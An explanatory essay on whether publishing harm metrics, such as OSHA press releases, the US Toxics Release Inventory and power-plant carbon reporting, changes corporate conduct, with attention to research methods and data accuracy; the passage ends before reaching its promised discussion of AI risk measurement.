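# How published measurements of harm have changed companies' conduct, and what AI risk measurements would need to do the same

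## How publishing a measured harm can change what a firm does

A harm metric is a number or grade that measures how much harm, or risk of harm, a firm's product or activity causes. Examples include the weight of toxic chemicals a factory releases in a year, a car's star rating in a crash test, the death rate among a surgeon's patients, and the error rate of face-analysis software on people with darker skin. Governments, insurers, researchers and campaigners have published harm metrics for decades, partly to inform people and partly in the hope that firms would do less harm. Some now publish them about AI companies. Whether publication changes what firms do varies a good deal from case to case.

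Disclosure is an old idea in American law. Congress required accurate food labels in 1906, after journalists described filthy meatpacking plants, and in 1933 and 1934 it made companies that sold stock to the public reveal their earnings and liabilities. But *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) dates the rise of disclosure as an everyday regulatory tool to the mid-1980s. Regulators in the 1960s and 1970s had favoured rules and penalties, and then for a while taxes, subsidies and trading schemes.

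### Measuring, publishing and penalising

Measuring a harm, publishing the result and penalising the firm are separate acts, and people often attribute the effects of one to another. An agency can measure a harm without publishing the result. Fung and colleagues write that the risk data American firms reported traditionally went to federal or state governments and mostly stayed in the files. An agency can also fine a firm without making the fine public. And a law can require firms to publish information without penalising them for what they publish. This is mandatory disclosure, a legal duty to publish or report specified information without a duty to reduce the harm it describes.

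In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) call policies of this kind "targeted transparency" to distinguish them from right-to-know laws, which open the government's own business to general scrutiny. Targeted transparency requires organisations, usually private ones, to release particular facts for a particular purpose, such as reducing injuries or corruption.

Publishing a measured harm puts pressure on a manager, but she has to guess who will react and how badly. Under a rule, she would know what she had to do, and under a pollution tax, she would know what each tonne would cost.

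If an agency inspects a factory, fines it and puts out a press release in the same month, and the factory then becomes safer, before-and-after figures for that factory can't show which action worked. The inspection may have shown the managers a hazard they had missed, or the fine or the newspaper coverage may have pushed them to make changes.

### The chain from number to conduct

Publishing a number leads to a safer car or a cleaner plant only if several steps follow. Someone outside the firm has to receive the number, understand it, and care enough to act on it. That action has to put pressure on the firm, and the firm has to be able to reduce the harm for less than the pressure costs it. Fung and colleagues call this sequence an action cycle, and it stops if any step fails.

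Their example of the cycle working is Los Angeles County's restaurant grades. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display an A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist that covers things like rodent droppings and hand washing. Diners see the grade when they are choosing where to eat, and they need no training to understand it. Early research found that A-graded restaurants gained revenue, C-graded ones lost it, and hygiene scores rose. Whether fewer people fell ill is harder to establish and more disputed.

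Publishing a measured harm does not always help. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and it recommended public reporting. The state reporting systems did little good. Patients often could not use the information when it reached them, because many hospital stays are unplanned and insurance and distance limit the choice of hospital. Surveys also suggested that most patients ignored hospital report cards and asked their doctor or family instead. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the Bush administration introduced in 2002 failed for a different reason. People heard them, but few knew what to do differently when the level was orange.

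*The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) concluded from cases like these that the main condition for success is "double-sided embeddedness". The information has to fit into how its users already make decisions, and the users' reaction has to fit into how managers already make theirs. A restaurant owner, for example, already checks the takings every night, so would notice if customers stayed away.

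Some scholars think this condition almost never holds. Ben-Shahar and Schneider make a sweeping version of that case in work reviewed by Bubb, a law professor at New York University. They argue that disclosure has failed repeatedly because it assumes people want to make careful decisions about everything, when most people would rather not decide. This seems largely right about consumers, but it weakens the case for harm metrics less than it appears to, because the reader who matters could instead be a purchasing manager, a union official or a nervous executive at a competitor.

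The firm's end of the chain gets less attention and can fail just as easily. The pressure barely affects some firms. Michael Toffel and Glen Dowell reported in The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* that large plants with few other establishments around them had worse pollution trends after disclosure than small ones did, probably because a dominant local employer can ignore complaints. Other firms respond to the pressure in unhelpful ways, so Fung and colleagues separate effects from effectiveness. Nutrition labels had an effect when food companies brought out "low fat" products, but where dieters then bought low-fat food that was high in calories, the labels had not done what their designers wanted.

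### Who applies the pressure

Publishing a measured harm can influence a firm's decisions through several channels of pressure. Customers can buy elsewhere, and business customers may be quicker to do so than shoppers. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer one week after the US workplace-safety regulator publicised the manufacturer's violations. Investors can sell their shares if they think a bad figure means clean-up costs, lawsuits or poor management. Neighbours can bargain more effectively with a nearby plant when they know what it emits. Staff can demand safer conditions or higher pay, or leave.

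The press mostly acts through the other groups, by reporting the number to people who would never have looked it up. Regulators can use a published figure to decide whom to talk to or inspect, plaintiffs can use it in court, and legislators can cite it when proposing a stricter law. A metric has a regulatory backstop when a bad result leads to a legal consequence, or credibly might.

Scholars disagree about which of these channels changes what firms do. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a recent article in the California Law Review, reviews American environmental disclosure and judges most of it a failure. The article sorts the possible mechanisms into persuasive, economic and legal ones. It argues that persuasion fails because new information seldom changes opinions for long, and changed opinions seldom change what people buy, since price matters more to them. There is some evidence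 for the economic mechanism, as share prices have dropped when firms disclosed pollution. But the drops were brief and new pollution controls are expensive, so a firm can sensibly wait for the price to recover. That leaves the legal mechanism, through which disclosed data can strengthen existing regulation, give plaintiffs a lead, or help bring about a new statute. The main example is California's Proposition 65, which requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer. Its listings led directly to new state and federal rules on toxic substances.

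The case against persuasion is stronger than the case for law. According to the same article, agencies often keep disclosed data where other offices can't use it, and disclosure has so far produced little litigation. Law is therefore the most promising of the three mechanisms, but it is unproven. The mechanisms also overlap. Investors who sell a polluter's shares may be betting on future regulation. An employer who fixes a hazard after reading about a competitor's fine may be worried about embarrassment or about the inspector, and may not know which.

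### Why a falling number proves little

Suppose a government starts publishing a harm metric, and five years later the total has dropped by 40%. This is weak evidence that publication worked, because another law may have come into force, a cheaper and cleaner technology may have arrived, or the dirtiest factories may have closed in a recession. If firms produce the metric themselves, they may also be reporting less harm without causing less.

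The last possibility is an instance of Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as saying that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Harm metrics commonly fail this way in a few forms. Gaming means improving the published number without a matching reduction in harm. Leakage means the harmful activity moves to places, products or firms that the metric does not cover. Fung and colleagues mention both in connection with toxic releases, where some manufacturers made only "paper" changes to their estimates and others may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps more toxic. Score compression means nearly everyone earns a top score, so the metric no longer separates good from bad. It can come from real improvement, but if every car model has five stars, buyers cannot use the ratings to choose between them.

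Researchers have a few ways to separate the effect of publicity from other influences. One is an event study, in which they estimate how a company's shares would normally have moved on the day of publication, given what the whole market did, and subtract that from the actual movement. If the market rose 1% and the shares of a named polluter, which usually track the market, fell 1%, the abnormal return is minus 2%. This is a good test of whether investors learned something they expected to cost money, but it doesn't show whether the firm then polluted less.

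Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group subject to disclosure with the change in a similar group that is not. Suppose emissions fall from 100 tonnes to 60 at plants that must publish them, and from 100 to 75 at exempt plants. The drop at the exempt plants estimates the effect of technology, recessions and other laws, so the researcher credits disclosure with 15 tonnes, not 40. This assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. Researchers cannot observe that directly. They can only check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand and look for anything else that affected only one group.

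A threshold comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity, needs a rule that triggers publicity at an arbitrary cutoff. Firms just above and just below the cutoff should be alike in everything except the publicity. This is usually the most convincing of the designs when such a cutoff exists, but its results apply only to firms near the cutoff, and most disclosure laws don't have one.

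### A worked example: press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace-safety law, had such a line for several years. OSHA and its state counterparts can inspect only a small fraction of the 8 million workplaces under the rules. Their 75,000 inspections in 2016 covered less than 1%. In May 2009, OSHA headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the regions. Only about one inspection in a hundred led to a penalty that large. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who ran the agency from 2009 to 2017, called this "regulation by shaming".

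The economist Matthew Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used OSHA's penalty cutoff for press releases to measure the effect of publicity. OSHA has inspected both a workplace fined $41,000 and one fined $39,000, and the penalties are almost the same, so comparing them isolates the effect of publication. Johnson looked mainly at other workplaces nearby in the same sector, whose managers would probably have seen the same newspaper or trade magazine. OSHA never announced the cutoff publicly, so most managers would have learned that they might be next from a press release about another workplace. He counted the violations that inspectors found at those neighbours over the following three years.

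The regional offices followed the rule loosely, which complicates the sums a little. Figures in Johnson's *Online Appendix* show that crossing the line raised the chance of a press release by about 24 percentage points. Neighbours within 5 km of a workplace just over the line had 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than neighbours of a workplace just under it. Since only about a quarter of the crossings produced an extra release, the effect of one release is 0.40 divided by 0.24, or 1.68 violations once the rounding is out of the way. The average below the line was 2.3, which makes the fall 73%. The effect shrinks as the circle widens:

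| Distance from the publicised workplace | Fewer violations per inspection | Average below the line | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 2.3 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 2.3 | about 36% |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 2.2 | about 37% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 2.2 | 30% |

Most accounts of the study repeat the 73% figure, but it is the least precise. Its standard error is 0.64 violations, so a conventional 95% interval runs from a fall of about a fifth to no violations at all. It is much more certain that violations fell than by how much.

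The other famous figure is that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. Johnson explained the arithmetic in an interview for Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020). In the three years after a release, OSHA conducts about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 50 km, and finds 30% fewer violations. An earlier study found that an inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 48%, so the release has roughly 30/48 of the effect of an inspection in each of the 311 cases. These rounded numbers give 311 × 30/48, or about 194 inspections, so the published 210 presumably comes from slightly different inputs.

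The total depends heavily on the radius used. An earlier draft, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), counted only the 20 or so inspections within 5 km and arrived at "at least 40", although its estimate of a release's effect on those neighbours was nearly the same. The comparison also leaves out any effect that an inspection without publicity has on other firms. That seems fair, because Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017) looked for such an effect on injury rates in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* and found only small declines that were not statistically significant.

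The basic result holds up well to several checks. Penalties did not bunch on one side of the cutoff, so neither managers nor inspectors seem to have adjusted them to avoid it. In the draft, Johnson tried moving the cutoff to penalty levels where nothing actually changed, and the effect vanished. It was also absent among nearby workplaces in other sectors. Two regions had used the $40,000 rule since at least 2002, and before 2009 the effect appeared only in those two.

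OSHA's inspectors count the violations, so a firm can't improve the figure by filling in a form differently. It could still tidy up for the inspector, so injuries are a better test. The draft measures these by counting inspections that followed a death or the hospitalisation of three or more workers. Over three years there were 0.13 fewer of these inspections among the neighbours of a workplace just over the line, 47% below the comparison average. Such accidents are rare and the result is only just significant (p = 0.041), but it is in the same direction as the result for violations.

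Johnson suggests that neighbouring employers reacted because they feared what organised workers would do with bad publicity. In counties where unions were strong, a release cut violations within 10 km by 1.77 per inspection, and where unions were weak the estimate was zero. The effect also seems to have been larger where the main newspaper was a small local one, which was more likely to run the story. Counties with strong unions differ from other counties in many ways, so this evidence is less secure than the main result. If Johnson's explanation is right, the policy would have less effect today, because unions and local newspapers have both been declining, as the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) points out.

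Another possible explanation is that the releases reminded managers that OSHA existed. Johnson tested one version of this, that managers read the releases to learn which hazards inspectors were targeting. If so, violations of the standards named in a release should have fallen more than other violations, but both fell by the same amount. Managers may still have feared inspections in general, and Michaels thought some employers acted to avoid one. Every release also announced a large fine, so the study measures what publicity adds to enforcement. A campaign group without inspectors can't assume its own press releases would reduce violations by 73%.

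Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many variables affect safety for anyone to credit a press release. The threshold comparison is meant to address that objection, because the other variables should be the same on both sides of the threshold. Foulke also expected any effect to be short-lived, but Johnson's estimate for the third year is about as large as the one for the first six months. His other complaint, that a firm with a hundred minor violations and a $5,000 penalty never got a press release however badly it was run, is harder to answer. The Trump administration dropped the policy in 2017, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

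## The US inventory of toxic chemical releases

In December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people who lived nearby. Americans who lived near chemical plants often didn't know what chemicals the plants held, and their towns had no plans for a leak. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. According to *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities* (Bui and Mayer, 2002), the law was meant to prepare towns for accidents, and regulators also hoped it would reduce everyday releases without formal limits. To prepare for accidents, it made sure that firefighters, hospitals and police knew where a plant stored its chemicals and how to handle them, among other measures. To reduce everyday releases, it created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of how many pounds of each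 listed chemical each plant releases in a year.

Reported releases fell quickly, and the inventory became the standard example of successful disclosure. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein ranked it among the most remarkable changes in American law in a generation. According to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, its reputation led to a wave of other disclosure rules and persuaded even people who doubt disclosure in general. Economists have argued for thirty years about how much of the fall in releases the inventory caused.

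### What plants have to report

A plant has to report if it belongs to a covered industry, has the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees, and makes, processes or uses more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical. Lion Technology's *From US EPA* (2024) gives example thresholds of 25,000, 10,000 and 100 pounds, depending on the chemical and what the plant does with it. ALL4's *TRI Reporting 2026* (2026), a consultancy's guide for firms, points out that the threshold applies to the amount a plant handles. A plant that uses 30,000 pounds of a solvent and releases none may therefore have to report, while one that uses 9,000 pounds and lets it all evaporate may not have to.

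The plant files a separate form for each chemical by 1 July of the following year. The form covers releases to air, water and land, as well as waste that the plant recycled, burned for energy or treated. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then publishes the figures.

The inventory law does not limit what a plant may release, so a plant can report a million pounds and be in full compliance. When the inventory began, other laws did little to limit toxic releases either. Bui explains in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (2005) that EPA had to base its standards on health alone, regardless of cost. For many toxic chemicals that would have meant a limit near zero, at enormous expense, so the agency set no limits for them. Federal standards for hazardous air pollutants did exist, but Bui and Mayer judged them a complete failure.

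In 1990, Congress told EPA to set standards for sources whose emissions pose a lifetime cancer risk of more than one in a million, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cancer Risk Is Still There, Even If the Data Isn't*. From then on, plants had a legal reason to reduce some of the releases they were reporting.

### How far reported releases have fallen

Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and by more than half in 22 states. The official figure for the first eleven years was a fall of about 43%. EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) reports that releases fell by 54% from 1998 to 2023, and by 21% from 2014 to 2023. In 2023, 21,669 facilities reported releasing 3.3 billion pounds of chemicals.

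The 43% and the 54% can't be combined into one long decline, because both the chemicals on the list and the industries that report changed. The list had just over 300 chemicals in 1987 and more than 600 by 1995. It has since grown to include many PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals" in products such as non-stick coatings. When EPA adds a chemical, the total can rise even if no plant has done anything differently. At first, only manufacturers reported. Metal mines now report too, and they accounted for 45% of all the pounds released in 2023, according to EPA's *Releases by Chemical and Industry* (2025).

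Many natural gas processing plants reported for the first time for 2022, and EPA's *Trends in Releases* (2024) attributes that year's 1% rise in total releases to them. EPA's ten-year chart in the next edition rightly leaves them out so that the years are comparable. The choice of years also affects the trend. Borst (2025), in *EPA*, a report for E&E News, points out that the analysis EPA announced as a decline also shows releases about 10% higher in 2023 than in 2021.

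Air releases fell by 245 million pounds between 2014 and 2023, and EPA says that electric utilities accounted for 138 million pounds, or 56%, of that fall. Only power stations that burn coal or oil have to report, and a station that closes or converts entirely to gas drops out of the inventory. In the previous edition's ten-year comparison, metal mines contributed most to the overall fall in releases by putting less waste on land. Neither reduction has much to do with factory managers responding to bad publicity in the local paper, so the recent totals are poor evidence for or against the effect of disclosure.

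Nobody tracked toxic releases before 1987, so the inventory's early years, which ought to be better evidence of its effects, can't be compared with the years before it. Bui also writes that researchers widely regard the first year's data as unreliable. Researchers have therefore had to look for the inventory's effects indirectly.

### Investors

The best-known evidence comes from share prices. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied EPA's first release of the figures, in June 1989. Journalists were more likely to write about firms with high figures, and the shares of firms in the inventory fell more than market movements would explain. On the first day, these firms lost an average of $4.1 million in share value.

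Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the firms whose shares fell most later reduced their emissions by more than other firms in their industries. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel (2011), in *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure*, cite the study as evidence that disclosure led companies to improve. But firms with unexpectedly high reported emissions probably had more cheap reductions available, and might have made them even if their shares had not fallen.

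Madhu Khanna and colleagues (1998) studied the chemical industry over several years of the inventory's publication. They argued that investors need more than one year's figures to tell whether a firm is doing better or worse than its competitors. Repeated publication was followed by significant share-price losses, and the firms that suffered them reduced their on-site releases. Those firms also sent more waste off-site, which the researchers counted as abatement, although it lowers releases around the plant by leaving the waste for someone else to deal with.

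Bui found a flaw in these event studies. An event study usually treats each firm's share-price movement as separate evidence, which is reasonable when firms have bad news on different days. But EPA releases every firm's figures on the same day. If the oil price jumps or a court makes an unfavourable ruling that day, many polluting firms' shares move together, so a hundred falling share prices may provide little more evidence than one.

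Even weak correlation between firms' returns can greatly increase the standard error of their average, as an invented example shows. Suppose the abnormal returns of 100 firms on publication day average minus 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 2%. If the returns are independent, the standard error of the average is 2%/√100, or 0.2%, so the fall is three standard errors from zero and looks convincing. But if every pair of firms has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard error is 2% × √(1/100 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 0.66%, and the same fall is less than one standard error from zero.

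When Bui corrected for the shared dates in a sample of petroleum companies, almost no significant abnormal returns were left, and companies that reported to the inventory looked much like companies that didn't. Hamilton's $4.1 million could still be a real effect, because oil companies are a small and unusual group and Bui did not rerun the wider samples. But the earlier studies did not correct for shared dates, so their significance tests overstate how certain the results are.

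### Refineries and state governments

Bui mainly studied the refineries themselves. They suit this kind of research because there are few of them, their technology is stable, and they can't easily switch to inputs that aren't on the inventory's list. Bui linked their reported releases to confidential census data on each plant's production and spending on pollution control.

The refineries became much cleaner after 1987 without changing their products or switching to unlisted chemicals. However, their toxic air releases closely followed their emissions of ordinary pollutants such as sulphur oxides, particulates and volatile organic compounds, which the law had limited for years. Toxic releases fell as refineries spent more on controlling those pollutants, and also varied with how strict local air rules were. One would expect this because volatile organic compounds include toxic ones such as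 benzene, so a refinery that fixes leaky valves to comply with smog rules will also release less benzene, whether or not anyone publishes the amount.

Bui concluded that people had given the inventory too much credit and conventional regulation too little. Another reason not to credit the whole early fall to publication is that EPA was asking firms for voluntary reductions in the same period. Under its "33/50" programme, firms agreed to cut certain chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995.

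Publication may still have reduced pollution indirectly. Refineries released less toxic pollution for their size in states that had added their own rules, such as statewide targets for toxic reductions. By 2004 some 35 states had expanded right-to-know laws of their own. Bui therefore thought publication most likely worked through state and local officials, who saw the figures and then regulated. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive, because states that set targets may have differed in other ways. It fits with an earlier study by Dennis Patten (1998), which found that states with worse pollution put more resources into environmental programmes after the disclosures.

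Cordis, Hsu and colleagues (2025) provide a different kind of evidence for a government channel in *Freedom of Information and Corporate Pollution*. They studied state laws that let people request government records, such as inspection reports or correspondence with a polluter, and scored each law's strength from 1 to 9. When a state's law changed, they compared firms' reported toxic releases before and after with those of firms in states where the law stayed the same. A one-point increase reduced a firm's emissions by about 5%. Emissions were also lower at plants in states with stronger laws than at similar plants just across a state border, which makes it less likely that local economic conditions explain the result.

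The reduction was larger in states with more corruption and more lenient environmental policies. That makes sense if the requests worked by putting pressure on officials who had been going easy on polluters. People can use published release figures to see what a plant emits, and an open-records law to see what the regulator has done about it. But the firms in this study reported their own emissions, so some of the 5% could be a change in reporting.

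### Neighbours and local managers

The inventory's designers expected much of the pressure to come from people living near the plants. If neighbours cared about the figures, house prices should have fallen near plants that turned out to be heavy polluters, and risen again as the plants cleaned up. Bui and Mayer looked for this pattern in Massachusetts house prices from 1987 to 1992, comparing repeated sales of the same houses so that differences between houses would not distort the results.

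Neither the first published figures nor the later reductions in releases had a significant effect on house prices. The estimates rule out, with 95% confidence, a price rise of more than 0.5% even where the fall in releases was one standard deviation above the average. The result was the same in places where many people read newspapers, so ignorance of the figures is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Releases also fell no faster in communities that should have found it easier to organise against a polluter.

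However, Doshi and colleagues cite work from 2006 that found lower house prices after disclosure. Bui and Mayer used average prices for whole postal areas, which could hide a loss on the streets closest to the plants. They also mention research on hazardous waste sites in which buyers responded once they had information about the cancer risk. Perhaps people care about the danger but can't judge it from a report of 40,000 pounds of a chemical they have never heard of.

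Even if house prices fell, the company that owns the plant would not necessarily be concerned. Bui and Mayer note that it might benefit if it wanted to buy cheap land and expand.

Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied which plants responded most when EPA enlarged its chemical list and thousands of plants had to publish figures for chemicals they had not had to report before. In The Regulatory Review, Toffel and Dowell reported that plants near their company's headquarters had better release trends than distant ones. So did plants with sister plants nearby, especially in the same industry. Expertise is easier to share over a short distance, and senior managers live near headquarters and have to face their neighbours.

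Privately owned plants also did better than plants owned by publicly traded companies. This counts against the idea that share prices drive the reductions, because private companies have no share price to protect. Toffel and Dowell suggest that private owners can plan further ahead. The comparison covers only plants that had to disclose, so it shows which plants responded most but not how much effect disclosure had overall.

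### Whether the reports are accurate

Plants report their own releases to the inventory, but EPA doesn't require them to measure what comes out of their chimneys, and few do. Many multiply their production by an emission factor, an often decades-old average release for a given industrial process. In 2006 EPA's inspector general concluded that such factors had significantly underestimated pollution from several industries. ProPublica reported that EPA's penalties are almost always for failing to file. The agency seldom penalises a wrong number, partly because it can hardly prove the number is wrong without measurements.

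In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared plants' reported emissions with readings from EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in measured concentrations. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other sources, so a mismatch doesn't prove that any particular plant misreported. But the mismatches do suggest that some of the celebrated decline in emissions was not real.

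De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many datasets with values ranging from tens to millions, about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. This pattern is called Benford's law, and it gives the expected share of numbers starting with the digit d as log₁₀(1 + 1/d). Guessed or invented numbers often have a different pattern. Judging by the monitor readings, the plants' reports for lead and nitric acid should have followed the law, but they didn't. The researchers concluded that plants were not reporting those emissions accurately.

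A later test was more favourable. *Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) examined the total pounds reported by 7,684 sites in areas with a history of flooding. The share of figures starting with each digit differed from what Benford's Law predicts by only about a third of a percentage point on average, and the study concluded that errors or manipulation were not widespread.

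That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. If every plant reported half of what it released, the numbers would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change the pattern. The method can catch made-up numbers but not uniform underestimation, which bad emission factors would produce. Adding up all of a site's chemicals can also hide a problem with one of them. So the 2024 result is compatible with the earlier one for lead and nitric acid.

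Errors can also make releases look more dangerous than they are. While mapping cancer risk from industrial air pollution, ProPublica's reporters found what looked like one of the worst hot spots in the country, downwind of a Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon. The factory had reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. EPA assumed that about a fifth of this was hexavalent chromium, a potent carcinogen, which came to 1,167 pounds for 2017. But Boeing had told Oregon's state regulator that it released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016.

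The state's figure was about right. Boeing had begun counting all the chromium-containing material it bought, and had forgotten to subtract what ended up on its aeroplanes or in its pollution filters. EPA staff had noticed the figures and asked the factory about them, but took no further action after the factory said they were accurate. Oregon's regulator, by contrast, requires plants to submit their calculations and checks them.

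ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 facilities that appeared to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% said they had made mistakes. That share can't be taken as the error rate for the whole inventory, because plants that overstated their releases are more likely to be among the 200. Plants also have much more reason to correct an overstatement than an understatement, as ProPublica's reporters acknowledged. Environmental groups estimated in 2004 that true releases of certain carcinogens were four to five times the reported amounts.

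Honest corrections can also be hard to tell apart from gaming. After EPA decided that ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise medical equipment, was 30 times more carcinogenic than it had thought, several facilities revised their past reports, and much of the country's reported ethylene oxide problem disappeared. The facilities may have found real mistakes once the figures mattered more, or they may have switched to a lower estimate, which the rules leave plenty of room to do.

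In the Boeing case, a public database listed a large release of a well-known carcinogen near several elementary schools for four years, but nobody outside EPA seems to have noticed. None of the 39 people ProPublica interviewed, some of whom worked at the factory, had heard about it. Disclosure didn't create the public pressure it was supposed to, because the release was listed in pounds of "chromium compounds" and wasn't translated into a cancer risk until reporters did so.

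### Pounds and risk

Pounds are a poor measure of harm because the inventory's headline total counts a pound of arsenic, mercury or dioxin the same as a pound of a far less dangerous chemical such as n-butyl alcohol, a common paint solvent. If a plant's only release changes from 10,000 pounds of n-butyl alcohol to 100 pounds of arsenic, its total falls by 99%. Harm also depends on where the chemical goes. About two-thirds of the pounds in 2023 went to land disposal, largely at metal mines and often far from anyone who could breathe them in. The reporting form also combines hexavalent chromium with the trivalent kind, which is not a known carcinogen, so a firm cannot report that it released only the safer kind.

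How states present the data affects what firms do as well as what readers understand. In *Information Disclosure Policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp compared states that only passed on the raw figures for plants within their borders with states that processed the figures into usable reports and analyses. Passing on the raw data reduced the pounds released but did little to reduce health risks, and in some instances was counterproductive. Processing the data significantly reduced health risks.

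A likely explanation is that firms judged on pounds released cut the pounds that are cheapest to cut, which aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. States that analysed the data may also have put more pressure on polluters in other ways, so state regulation could explain some of the effect. Either way, the study seriously weakens the use of the falling total as proof of better health.

More recently, ProPublica processed EPA's modelled data into a map of more than a thousand hot spots of cancer-causing air. After it published the map, over a thousand people who lived in or near the hot spots contacted ProPublica, and residents circulated petitions, filled town halls and applied for grants to monitor their air. EPA's administrator said the agency was incorporating much of ProPublica's work into its own system.

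EPA has since published less of this kind of analysis. Its report on the 2022 inventory had pages on potential risks and a risk-screening trend, but the contents list for the 2023 edition has neither. In November 2025, EPA added 2024 figures to most of its online inventory tools, but its list of data updates still showed the risk-screening tool using 2022 figures.

EPA made a larger change to a separate programme in April 2026, when it released data on toxic air pollution without estimates of the cancer risk. It had published those estimates since 2002, basing them partly on emissions that industry reports itself. In 2023, researchers at the Union of Concerned Scientists used them to identify 23 sterilisation plants whose ethylene oxide raised the local cancer risk, and campaigners used the results to press for tighter limits. The April release still included emissions and concentrations,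 but to work out the risk themselves, people would have to analyse almost 200 pollutants at more than 8 million locations, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

EPA is still expanding the inventory. In February 2026 it added another PFAS chemical, with a reporting threshold of 100 pounds and the first reports due in July 2027. An EPA spokesperson told the news outlet Grist that the agency would keep posting its air emissions and concentration data. She did not say why the cancer estimates were missing or whether EPA still calculates them, according to *EPA's cancer-risk data has gone dark* (2026), Grist's story as republished by Government Executive.

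## Carbon reporting by US power plants

The US government already had carbon dioxide figures for power plants of every size in 2010, when it started requiring the larger ones to report to a new and much more visible database. Economists can therefore compare emissions before and after the change, which they could not do for toxic releases because nobody had tracked those before the toxic inventory began.

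EPA set up the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program after Congress called for it in a spending law. Any facility that emits at least 25,000 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year has to file an annual report. The first reports came in 2011 and covered 2010. EPA checks the figures and puts them on a website where anyone can find a facility on a map or sort facilities by industry and fuel. About 8,000 facilities report, and together they produce roughly half of US emissions. To stop reporting, a facility has to stay under 25,000 tons for five years in a row, or under 15,000 for three.

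The reporting programme doesn't limit emissions. Its main purpose was to inform future climate policy, such as a carbon tax or emission standards, so a manager whose plant reported high emissions could reasonably have worried about being taxed or regulated later.

### Testing the effect of visibility

In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) studied power plants that burned coal, oil or gas between 2004 and 2018. Their figures came from eGRID, an older government dataset that covers plants on both sides of the 25,000-ton threshold. eGRID was public, but it came out about every other year as raw spreadsheets. A patient analyst could already have found most of what the mandatory reporting programme revealed about power plants, so the study measures the effect of making the information prominent.

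The researchers calculated the emission rate of each of 2,055 plants, in pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity. They then used a difference-in-differences method, comparing how the rate changed after 2010 at reporting plants and at the others, while controlling for fixed differences between counties and for anything that affected all plants in a given year.

Emission rates at reporting plants fell by 7%, or about 130 pounds per megawatt-hour, relative to the other plants. Other versions of the calculation gave falls of 4% to 10%. The 4% estimate came from a check in which the researchers calculated emissions from the fuel burned rather than using the plants' reported emissions. That check covers a shorter period but is less exposed to misreporting, so 4% may be the safer figure.

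These figures are all rates. A plant that cuts its rate by 7% but generates 10% more electricity emits about 2% more carbon dioxide. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that firms covered by the programme reduced their carbon intensity more than other firms did, but did not reduce their absolute emissions more.

Some of the reduction came from plants changing fuels. Coal gives off nearly twice as much carbon dioxide as natural gas for the same amount of heat. After 2010, reporting plants had 55% higher odds of changing their main fuel, and the plants that switched had been burning coal or oil.

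The study is also most open to doubt here, because gas became cheap relative to coal in the same years. Yang and colleagues reply that the threshold is arbitrary, so a coal plant just above it should be no likelier to switch than a similar one just below. But their main comparison is between all reporting plants and all other plants, and most reporting plants are far above the threshold. A plant with a typical emission rate reaches 25,000 tons at around 27,000 megawatt-hours a year, while the average plant in the sample generates 1.3 million. If cheap gas changed the economics of big plants more than small ones, the estimated effect of disclosure would include some of the effect of gas prices. The two groups did follow similar trends before 2010, which is reassuring, but gas prices had their largest effect later.

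Other regulation is a less likely explanation. Plants in counties that were breaching federal air-quality limits were under more pressure to clean up, but the effect there was about the same as elsewhere. Emission rates also did not rebound after the government abandoned the Clean Power Plan, a set of carbon limits that never took effect. This second piece of evidence is weak, because a company that has converted a coal plant to gas is unlikely to convert it back after a rule is dropped.

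### Who owned the plants

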